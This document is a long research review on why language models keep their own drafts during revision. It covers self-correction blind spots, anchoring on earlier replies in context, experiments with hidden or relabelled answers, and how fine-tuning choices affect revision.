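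The idea that a model holds on to its own draft comes from research on models as judges. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, cite two studies from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models recognize their own text and favour it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that this bias grows when a model refines its own output in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. A model that overrates its draft has less reason to change it. But it could still make a change that someone asks for, so a bias in judging doesn't show that models hold on to their drafts.

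A proper test presents the same text to the model as its own and as someone else's, with nothing else changed. A chat model reads the conversation as one long text, with markers separating the user's parts from the model's, and has no private memory of writing a draft. Researchers can therefore make a text the model's "own" by telling the model that it wrote the text, by putting the text in the model's part of the conversation, or by letting the model write it and continuing from there. The studies below use different methods, which explains some of their disagreement.

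### Changing an answer after advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. After answering, the model received a second message with advice attributed to another model, and could change its answer. The researchers made up the advice, which agreed with the model's answer, opposed it or was blank, and the adviser's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

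Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed 32.5% of its answers when it could not see them and 13.1% when it could. All the changes to visible answers came after opposing advice. Three other models also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones, as the table shows. A fifth, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice at all, so the researchers could not analyse it further.

| Model | Gap between hidden and visible answers, all advice | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible |
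|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Some of the gap between hidden and visible answers reflects chance rather than stubbornness. The models ran at temperature 1, so a model that can't see its first answer may happen to pick the other option the second time. This is clearest in GPT-4o, which changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones when the advice was blank. That condition accounts for most of its overall gap. When the advice opposed its first answer, GPT-4o changed its answer at nearly the same rate whether or not it could see the first one.

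Keeping an answer after opposing advice can also be the right decision. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks option A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep B. Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' confidence with this ideal. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its answer, opposing advice left its confidence 0.30 too low on average. When it could, its confidence was 0.09 too high, which is much closer to the ideal. For the 27B version, the error went from −0.34 to +0.01. Gemma overreacts to disagreement, and the sight of its own answer roughly cancels this out. With blank advice there was nothing to cancel, and the visible answer made Gemma 3 12B overconfident by 0.21.

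Kumaran and colleagues then tested two explanations for why a visible answer had this effect. The first was that the model was just copying it. They switched to a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its real ones, so it was not just copying. The second explanation was that the model gives more weight to anything in the conversation than to what it learned in training. To test this, they invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).

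In the last test, the second message instead described the original answer as the work of another model of similar size. The model changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, so the gap was no longer significant. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is biased only towards its own answers, and they attribute this to a drive for self-consistency.

This is the best evidence for the authorship hypothesis, and it is surprising. A model's own earlier answer should give it little new information, since the same model produced it with the same knowledge. Another model's answer is at least a second opinion, so a rational reader would give that answer more weight.

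The test has two weaknesses, though. The new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the answer because of that warning, not because another model wrote it. The researchers also seem to have run this version only on Gemma 3 12B, so GPT-4o and o1-preview might behave differently.

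The answers were also single letters, and the researchers leave open whether the effect extends to free-form text. The effect is not limited to questions about latitude, since a regression fitted to four-option trivia questions, with a term for whether the answer was visible, carried over well to school mathematics. In these short tasks, the model's initial confidence predicted which answers it would change, but in the reasoning tasks of *Feedback Friction*, confidence predicted improvement poorly.

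### Noticing an error that nobody has pointed out

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user asked only the question, and the model had to continue a reply that already began with the wrong answer. Neither version mentioned an error. In one example, the question was "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted answer was 3. A model explained that the answer was 2 when the mistake was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the mistake was in its own reply.

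Tsui measures the difference as a *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the model is equally accurate whether the error is in the user's turn or its own, and a blind spot of 1 means that it recovers only from errors in the user's turn. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 99.7% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 0.57.

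Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is the relative drop in the recovery rate when an error is in the model's own turn instead of the user's, not the share of errors the models missed. On a set of real mathematical errors, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18.1% of errors in the user's turn and 2.0% of those in its own. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model could not do most of the problems wherever the error appeared.

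The benchmark has three sets of errors, and the accuracies behind the average are easier to interpret than the ratio.

| Set | Planted error | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (286 items) | Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC (1,313 items) | Mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted in a school mathematics solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
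| PRM800K-SC (448 items) | Real model error in a harder mathematics solution | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with errors in their own turn than with errors in the user's turn.

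The last column of the table shows the benchmark's best-known result, which Tsui got by adding the word "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently knew enough to fix most of these errors but did not do so until they were prompted to reconsider.

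Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark cannot measure the harm rate of "Wait", the share of correct answers that the word would turn wrong. A simple recheck prompt can have a high harm rate. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models yes-or-no questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o then abandoned 11.3% of its correct answers, and Llama-3.1-8B 58.8%.

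Tsui wrote the mistakes into the models' turns, so the blind spot is not strictly a failure to correct one's own mistakes, as it is often described. The two versions also differ in more than the apparent author. A user who asks a question and supplies an answer is inviting a check, whereas a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its reply and would most naturally stop. This difference could produce the blind spot without any attachment to one's own work. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate authorship from conversational role, and claims an effect of role, not of authorship.

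Further experiments suggest that the role itself matters. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations at the end of an error in its own turn and at the end of the same error in the user's message. Subtracting that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn made it treat the error more like the user's. On the school mathematics set, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy stayed well below the 65.2% that Llama reached with errors in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this difference, so it must work largely through a different mechanism.

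Tsui attributes this to training data, which consists mostly of polished answers that contain no corrections. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui checked, the median response contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in a large set of responses from reasoning models the median was 170. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 responses from reasoning models, its blind spot fell by 76.0%. If this explanation is right, the model keeps its draft because it lacks the habit of correcting itself, not because it is attached to its own writing.

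### Errors the models really made

An authorship test should use errors that the model made itself. Tsui tried this with three small models from the Qwen and Llama families, but the blind-spot formula doesn't work for such errors. Researchers find them by collecting answers that the model got wrong and left uncorrected, so its accuracy on those answers in its own turn is zero by construction. The formula then gives a blind spot of 100% for any model that fixes at least one of the errors in the user's message, whether it fixes one in a thousand or all of them.

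Tsui therefore reports only the share of these errors that the models corrected when the errors appeared in the user's message. This share ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and dataset. Tsui treats it as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch.

I read this number as evidence against the authorship hypothesis, at least for small models. These models recovered from most of the planted errors when the errors were presented as the user's, but from at most about a tenth of their own. The most likely reason is that a model's real mistakes fall where its knowledge is weak, and relabelling doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Even the 4.3% to 10.8% may overstate the effect of relabelling. A model that sees its error in a user's message also gets a second attempt at the problem, and some second attempts would succeed wherever the first answer appeared.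 A fair comparison would also give the model a second attempt with the error in its own turn.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way a model generates text. They ask whether a small error in the model's internal state grows or fades as it writes. If *h*ₜ is the state after token *t*, the matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in *h*ₜ₋₁ alters *h*ₜ. The product of these matrices, *F*, maps an error at the start of the text to the resulting error at the end. The spectral radius ρ of *F* is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying *F* repeatedly shrinks every error toward zero; otherwise, some errors persist or grow.

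Their main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They argue that an error the model generates then persists and makes the wrong continuation look as plausible as the right one. An error in the user's message does not have this effect because it enters as fixed text.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- each matrix *J*ₜ has a bounded size;
- each state is the previous state plus a smooth correction, *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, earlier tokens);
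- the largest eigenvalue of *F* occurs only once.

A fourth, that training steps have limited size, supports a separate theorem about reinforcement learning.

The second assumption does not fit transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to that of the layer below for the same token, rather than adding a correction to the state of the previous token. The theory also does not match Tsui's main test. Its central contrast is between an error the model generates and one supplied as fixed text, but both errors in that test were supplied as fixed text.

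The explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. Petrova and Vejsiu give each such word a sensitivity κ between 0 and 1, the relative size of the change it makes to the model's state, and state that the word triggers correction if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word that changes the state would pass the threshold. The paper calls the threshold vacuous in this range, but by its own theorem a blind spot exists only there. To account for Tsui's result, the paper sets ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, below the sensitivity of 0.243 for "Wait". But at 0.95 the theorem predicts no blind spot to remove. The proof also contradicts itself, since it derives that κ must stay below the threshold and then concludes that κ must exceed it.

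The paper reports experiments that agree with the theory, but I would not rely on this account because its figures are inconsistent. It gives 64.5% as the blind spot of its four text models without any intervention, but that is Tsui's average for 14 models. The paper's own measurements for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%.

### Accepting a correct edit

Guey and Bougault tested the effect of authorship most directly. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft, and IFEval's official checker confirmed that it broke a requirement. The researchers then generated small edits and kept one that, according to the checker, fixed the fault without breaking another requirement.

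Two models decided whether to accept that edit. The *author* was the model that had written the draft, and it decided inside the same conversation, with the task and its draft still in view. The *fresh* model came from another model family. It saw the same task, draft and edit in a new conversation, with the draft labelled neutrally as "a draft response". Neither learned that a program had approved the edit. Each decided three times, and the measure was

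gap = author's rejection rate − fresh model's rejection rate

A positive gap would mean that authors resist corrections to their own work.

| Family that wrote the draft | Drafts | Author's rejection rate | Fresh model's rejection rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
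| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

Over all 85 drafts, models that had written the draft rejected correct edits slightly less often than fresh models did. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points, which includes zero. Guey and Bougault describe the bias as "weak or absent" and caution that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The bound is tighter for the effect in question here, since at the upper end of the interval, models reject correct edits to their own drafts only 2.7 points more often.

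The interval doesn't account for differences in strictness among the fresh models used for comparison. The authoring models' rejection rates are all between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the fresh models' range from 8.8% to 43.6%, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the fresh models' strictness. If strict fresh models raised the overall fresh rate, they could hide a real authorship effect. Guey and Bougault suggest having all the other model families judge each draft. Comparing each model with itself in a fresh conversation would be better still, because its strictness would be the same on both sides.

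Two smaller pilots gave similar results, though neither is strong evidence. In one, the models that wrote the 27 drafts and fresh models each accepted 84.0% of the edits. In the other, a single model saw each draft twice and accepted 44.3% of the edits when the draft was labelled as its own and 43.5% when it was labelled as another model's. Using the same model for both held strictness constant, but the pilot had only 11 drafts, and the model rejected many edits as duplicates of others.

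Authors rejected correct edits 39 times, citing a flaw in the edit in 38 cases and a preference for the original in one. One author objected that the edit added the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. That objection is fair, because the program checked only the listed requirements, and an edit can meet them all and still make the poem worse. These reasons are weak evidence about motive, however, because a model defending its draft could also cite a flaw, and because GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, classified the reasons.

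All four models are mid-range and now fairly old. The researchers chose them because stronger models make too few mistakes on IFEval to study. The requirements are also simple enough to satisfy with a single small edit. A model responding to a critique of an essay's argument has much more room to prefer its own version, and the judging studies found the bias most clearly in free-form text.

### Three different abilities

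The results conflict less than they seem to, because the models had to do different things.

| What the model had to do | Study | What made the text its own | Effect of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice an error that nobody mentioned | Tsui | The text's place in the model's turn | Large, with an average blind spot of 64.5% |
| Choose again after advice | Kumaran and colleagues | The prompt's statement of who had answered | A visible answer lowered changes by 19 points, and by none if another model had given it |
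| Accept or reject a correct edit | Guey and Bougault | The model had written it | None detected |

One reading is that a model needs a reason to look for an unmentioned error, which a user's question provides and its own finished sentence does not. The even-number test fits this reading. Gemma's wrong answers were also in its own turns, but it changed about three quarters of them when the next message invited it to reconsider.

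A model that chooses again after advice is weighing uncertain evidence. It cannot check the latitude of a town it barely knows, so small cues about whom to trust can determine its choice, and "you said B" may be one of them. But such a cue is easily outweighed. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could see the answers they had written themselves and still abandoned many correct ones. "Are you sure?" puts more pressure on a model than the blank advice in the latitude test, after which Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer. Inside Llama-3-8B, the balance between the right and wrong answer developed in much the same way after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong."

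Accepting a correct edit is the easiest revision task for a model. Someone else has found the problem and written the fix, and the model only has to compare two versions of a short text, so who wrote the draft can have little effect on its choice.

Revision after a written critique falls between these tasks. The critique identifies the error, so the blind spot should matter much less than when a model checks its own work unprompted. The model still has to write the repair, which is harder than approving one. I suspect that authorship plays a small part in the unchanged revisions and cosmetic edits that follow a clear critique, and that the draft itself plays a larger part, whoever wrote it. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same faulty draft and critique twice, first with the draft in the model's own turn and then with it in the user's message. If authorship matters, unchanged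 revisions and cosmetic edits should be more common when the draft is in the model's own turn.

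## Does seeing the old draft pull the revision back towards it?

People who ask a model for a revision normally leave the draft in the prompt, where it could influence the result no matter who wrote it. The *context hypothesis* is that text in the input makes the same words and approach more probable in the output. Some of this influence is useful, since a revision should keep what was good about the draft. It is called *anchoring* when an earlier answer influences the output more than the evidence for that answer justifies.

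Unlike the authorship hypothesis, this explanation implies that having a second model revise the draft may not help. If the old text itself is the cause, the second model will tend to reproduce it too, and the user has to take the draft out of the prompt.

### How a model copies from its input

A transformer computes the probability of each possible next token partly with attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens, including those in the draft, to the current position.

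Some attention heads copy text from earlier in the context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next.

Suppose a model is revising the database answer and has just written `DELETE FROM`. The draft contains the same words followed by `users`, so an induction head makes `users` more probable. The draft's command stopped after `users`, so copying then favours stopping there again, which reproduces the fault. But the input also includes the critique, which contains `WHERE status = 'inactive'`. If the model writes `WHERE`, the same mechanism helps it copy the rest of the condition. This may be one reason Qwen3-8B, in the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, repaired more answers when the feedback explained the repair than when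 it only identified the problem.

A modest increase in each token's probability compounds over a sentence. Suppose a model that can't see the draft would choose each token of a 30-token sentence from the draft with probability 0.8. It would write that exact sentence about once in 800 attempts, because 0.8³⁰ is about 0.0012. If seeing the draft raises each probability to 0.99, the model would write the sentence word for word about 74% of the time.

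Repetition can also reinforce itself. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) put copies of a sentence into a model's context and found that the sentence became more probable as the number of copies grew. The increase was larger for sentences that were probable to begin with. A model's own draft is usually probable text for that model, so each unchanged revision left in the conversation should make another one more likely.

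Both papers predate ChatGPT, and Olsson and colleagues had only indirect evidence for large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) supported the copying account by switching off a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. None of this work tested revision after a critique, so it shows that models can copy a draft but doesn't measure how often they do.

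### Ordinary conversations with the replies removed

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took real conversations from two public collections and had four models write the next reply. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. Each saw either the full conversation or one of four shortened versions:

- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply;
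- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply;
- the most recent exchange and the new message;
- the new message alone.

GPT-5 then judged the response to each shortened version against the response to the full conversation. Removing the replies lowered quality modestly, but the models stayed on topic about equally well. Replacing the replies with summaries often gave better results than keeping them in full. Only the version with no history did much worse.

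This doesn't yet show anchoring, because the earlier replies may have been irrelevant. A model classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as largely self-contained, meaning they could be answered without those replies.

The evidence for anchoring comes from 729 GPT-5.2 responses, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 104 (14.3%) as polluted, meaning that an error, a false fact or a stylistic habit had carried over from an earlier reply. In one conversation, the user had code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and asked for t-SNE, a similar method, instead. With the old code in the prompt, the model carried one of UMAP's settings into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. When the old code was left out of the prompt, the t-SNE code was correct.

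In the most common type, with 39 cases, the response stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or asked for something else. This type is the closest to an unchanged revision or a cosmetic edit, and it makes up about 5% of the 729 responses. The rate is presumably higher among actual requests for a revision, because many of the responses were to messages that didn't ask for a correction.

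Huang and colleagues also tested whether any long text would have the same effect. They took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages. The judge found no pollution in any of the 96 new responses. This result is weaker than it sounds because the judge was checking for material carried over from earlier replies, and the unrelated text contained little that could plausibly carry over. Rerunning the same 96 turns with the original replies in place would show how many cases disappear by chance.

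### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Removing the model's earlier replies helps most when it has answered too early. The benchmark *Lost in Conversation* splits a complete question into fragments and has a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Models tend to guess the missing details, and their guesses stay in the conversation after the user supplies the real ones.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compared full conversation histories with histories that left out the model's replies, on this benchmark and two others. In the second benchmark, a simulated user starts with an incomplete mathematics or coding request and then answers questions about it. In the third, the model is a telephone company's support agent and runs diagnostic tools. The table gives success rates first with the replies kept, then with them removed.

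| Task | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question revealed in fragments | 60.4% → 74.5% | 51.3% → 69.5% | 60.4% → 68.2% |
| Incomplete request, then discussion | 55.0% → 60.0% | 52.5% → 52.5% | 60.0% → 62.5% |
| Technical support with tools | 68.4% → 0% | 70.2% → 0% | 78.9% → 0% |

The gains in the first row are large, but the researchers chose questions that models often failed in this format, and the user's messages contain the whole question by design. In the second row, the biggest difference is two problems out of 40. The last row contains zeros because the results of the diagnostic tools exist only in the agent's turns. Without them, the agent repeated its checks until it ran out of steps.

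Another test, on 107 database questions that the researchers had not selected for difficulty, gives a better idea of how much harm the replies do. GPT-5.4 mini answered 56.1% correctly when it could see its earlier replies, 69.2% when it could not, and 94.4% when the whole question came in one message. Removing the replies therefore recovered about a third of the loss. The rest must have other causes, such as the difficulty of assembling requirements from several messages.

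### A critique with and without the old text

The same paper comes close to the most relevant test here, which would compare revisions made after a critique with the draft visible or hidden. A separate model reads only the user's messages and writes a statement of what the user wants, then compares the replies with that statement and lists what they got right and wrong. In one condition, the researchers added this analysis to the conversation, so the old replies stayed in view. In the other, they replaced the conversation with the statement and the list of correct work.

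With GPT-5 mini on hard questions, hiding the replies raised success from 52.6% to 57.9% on code and from 32.0% to 48.0% on database questions. On mathematics it lowered success from 80% to 75%. These are single runs on about 20 questions each, and the improvement on code is one problem out of 19.

In the larger comparison, on the fragmented questions in the table, hiding the replies made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% with the replies hidden and 77.0% with them visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 68.4% and 67.0%, and Kimi K2.6 scored 74.3% and 73.8%. A visible draft seems to do little harm when the prompt also has a full statement of the requirements and a list of specific errors. An ordinary critique usually contains much less than that, so the draft may matter more in everyday revision.

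The analyser was much easier to mislead. When it could see the old replies while working out what the user wanted, success fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database questions. On mathematics and code, this was worse than having no analysis. Instructing the analyser to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap. The samples are small, but drops this large are unlikely to be noise. A critic who reads a draft before working out the requirements may adopt the draft's misunderstanding and then approve it.

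Most of an old reply is harmless, though. The researchers took 111 passages from replies in 30 conversations and regenerated the final answer with and without each one. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. For 16 passages, removal moved accuracy up or down by at least 25 points, compared with about nine expected by chance. Removing a false statement that the researchers had planted raised accuracy by 37 points, while removing a planted passage with the full requirements and the correct query lowered it by 45. The damage seems to come from a few wrong statements that later reasoning depends on.

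### Failed code in the prompt

Two studies described earlier found large gaps between revising and starting again. İşcan's code models solved more hard cases from scratch than when they could see their failed code. In the study by Chen, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B repeated its mathematics errors when revising far more often than it made them in independent answers. The models in both comparisons were small and received no specific critique.

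*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) tested larger models (GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on repairing Python and Java programs from four benchmarks, with up to ten further attempts. The prompt carried forward either the critique alone or the full history of attempts. The full history did not improve the recovery rate (*p* > 0.35), and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on APPS-Comp, the set of competition problems.

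Among the attempts that never recovered, about 49% produced the same wrong program ten times with the full history, compared with about 38% with the critique alone. Self-reinforcing repetition would produce a difference in this direction, but the two percentages describe different sets of failures, and 38% is a lot of repetition without the history. The latest failed program was probably still in the prompt, since the models were supposed to refine it. If so, the comparison measures the effect of the older attempts but not the effect of the latest draft.

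The paper's other results suggest that the task matters more than the prompt. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Some of the repeated programs may have been the model's best guess, whether or not it saw the old code.

The instruction to edit can also have its own effect, since a model told to edit might make only small changes. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), models wrote programs that control robots. Editing a failed program changed it less than writing a new one did, and only 21.4% of failures recovered in the main evaluation of editing. The editing prompt both showed the old code and asked for an edit, and the researchers leave open which was responsible.

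*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gave coding models the same information about 42 failed programs and had them edit either the failed code or the original it had evolved from. Whether safety recovered depended on which version they edited. But the original was correct, so the difference may reflect how much repair was needed as well as any copying of the fault.

### The same pull from another model's text

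Several of these experiments used replies that the tested model had not written. The main runs by Huang and colleagues used the replies stored in the datasets. In one experiment from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 continued conversations in which GPT-5.2 had gone wrong. The researchers then replaced each conversation with the cleaned-up statement of the task, as before. The success rate rose in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, including from 7% to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2 on code.

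The cleaned-up version added an analysis as well as removing text, so the size of the gain doesn't measure anchoring. The result does show that a model can fail after someone else's misunderstanding, which a theory that models are attached to their own work would not predict. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a visible answer had no such effect when the prompt attributed it to another model, but here the borrowed replies appeared unlabelled in the model's own turns.

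The position of the text may therefore still matter. In one of the tests with unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised to the user that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had written none of the Wikipedia passages. An old reply seems able to influence a new one even if the model didn't write it. These studies don't show whether the same text would have less influence in the user's message, a question that Tsui's blind-spot experiments raise.

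### When the next answer needs the old one

A request like "sharpen sentence 2", which researchers call *referential*, makes no sense without the draft. A request can also depend on the model's reply without mentioning it, as when a user supplies the next detail of a plan the model proposed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* sorted user messages by type and had GPT-5 mini judge the answers. Dropping the model's earlier replies helped when the user asked something new or gave feedback on the last reply, but hurt when the user carried on without mentioning that reply.

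Dropping the model's earlier replies helped even for feedback messages. Many corrections contain enough information to start again, as "use t-SNE instead" does when the user's earlier messages describe the data. Others depend on the earlier reply. In one conversation from Huang and colleagues, the user asked for references and then wrote that the second one did not work. Without the list in its input, a model cannot identify which reference to replace.

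Good replies can also preserve requirements that the user mentioned only in passing. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 209 long conversations. In one, the user complains early on about cat hair on the sofa and, dozens of messages later, asks for ten easy flowers to grow. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a list that includes them is wrong. A careful early reply might have stated a rule about cat-safe plants, which would be easier to apply later than the remark about cat hair.

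In a side experiment, 17 models answered the final question after seeing their own replies, replies written by GPT-5.5, or the user's messages alone. Each answer's score is the weighted share of requirements it met.

| What the task required | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a passing remark | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Tracking values that changed repeatedly | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
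| Withholding a plan until a condition is met | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Good replies raised scores by about 12 points over no replies when the model had to remember a remark. The models' own replies lowered scores on tracking changes. If the user raises a price from 99 to 129 and then restores it, an old summary with the price at 129 remains in the conversation and competes with the current value. Removing the replies helped about as much as replacing them with better ones. In the last row, where models usually fail by acting too soon, the history made little difference.

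On the memory task, strong and weak models differed in a way the averages don't show. Without its own earlier replies, GPT-5.4 rose from 62.1% to 71.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 48.5% to 69.6%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 35.0% to 16.6%. A capable model may recognise on its own that a stray remark is important, while a weaker one seems to depend on an earlier reply having spelled it out. The figures for individual models are rough, because each comes from a single run on about 35 tasks, judged by one model.

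### When to start afresh

Starting over should help when the draft's basic approach is wrong and the user can restate the whole request in one message. It is also worth trying when the model has returned the same faulty text two or three times, because more copies in the history are unlikely to help. The database request is a good candidate, because "Delete the accounts whose status is inactive" states the whole task and the draft adds only a dangerous command.

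Starting over without the history is a poor choice when the draft is mostly right. Rewriting a long essay to fix one bad paragraph could make the good paragraphs worse. Starting over also discards anything that exists only in the history, such as test output, the results of earlier commands or decisions that the user accepted without repeating them. An agent halfway through a job usually has a lot of this information.

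The evidence is mixed on keeping a summary instead of the full history. Summaries worked well in the ordinary conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, where a one-sentence summary probably dropped the faulty detail along with most other details. On the 107 database questions, a model instructed to compress the history faithfully scored 53.3%, slightly below the 56.1% for the full history. Once the researchers removed the instruction to find errors, the model didn't flag a mistake by the assistant in any of its 340 summaries, so the mistakes stayed in. Summarising earlier attempts also helped little in the study by Yen and colleagues, changing success by between −14.4 and +1.8 points.

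A restart works better if the new prompt takes the requirements from the user's own messages, adds the facts that tests or tools have established, and leaves out the draft's reasoning. If the draft has to stay, because the request refers to it or most of it is good, the critique should give the replacement text where possible, so that the model has the correct wording to copy as well as the draft's errors.

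## Can training teach a model to leave its draft alone?

Starting afresh avoids a model's tendency to keep its draft, while training can strengthen or weaken that tendency. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts a model to make example outputs more probable given their inputs. *Reinforcement learning* gives each of the model's own outputs a numerical score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Both have produced models that hardly ever revise, although the researchers were trying to teach them to revise.

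### Choosing revisions by their similarity to the critique

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) begins by testing whether models can make a requested change at all. Each test sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the instruction named up to three to remove. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. GPT-3 models with an estimated 6.7 billion parameters or fewer succeeded in at most 9% of cases. Even the 175-billion-parameter version, the best model of the time, succeeded in only 38.5%.

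The researchers then used the largest models to summarise Reddit posts. A model wrote a summary of each of 100 posts, the researchers wrote feedback on it, and the model produced 20 revisions. To choose one for training, they used an embedding model *E*, which turns a text into a list of numbers. They scored each revision *y* by its cosine similarity to the feedback *f*:

score = *E*(*f*) · *E*(*y*) / (|*E*(*f*)| × |*E*(*y*)|)

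The revision with the highest score became the training example. Their reason was that feedback often describes what the improved text would look like.

This rule does not exclude a revision that merely repeats the critique. A word-for-word copy of the feedback has the same embedding as the feedback, so it scores 1, the maximum. In the database example, suppose the critique is "Add a condition so that only inactive accounts go." A revision that reads "The command needs a condition so that only inactive accounts go" could easily outscore one that contains the corrected command, because SQL code has less in common with an English sentence. A revision that keeps the fault can also outscore one that fixes it. If the feedback on a summary is "Leave out the part about the dog", a summary that mentions the dog may be closer to the feedback than one that doesn't.

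The draft plays no part in the formula either, so a revision identical to the draft competes on equal terms with the other 19.

In practice the rule did better than this suggests, probably because a model that has to write a summary seldom returns a critique. The selected revisions used at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without feedback. The other 28% used none of it but still went into training. People preferred summaries from the fine-tuned model to those from a model trained on the unrevised summaries in 57% of comparisons, but the standard error was 5 points, so the advantage is uncertain.

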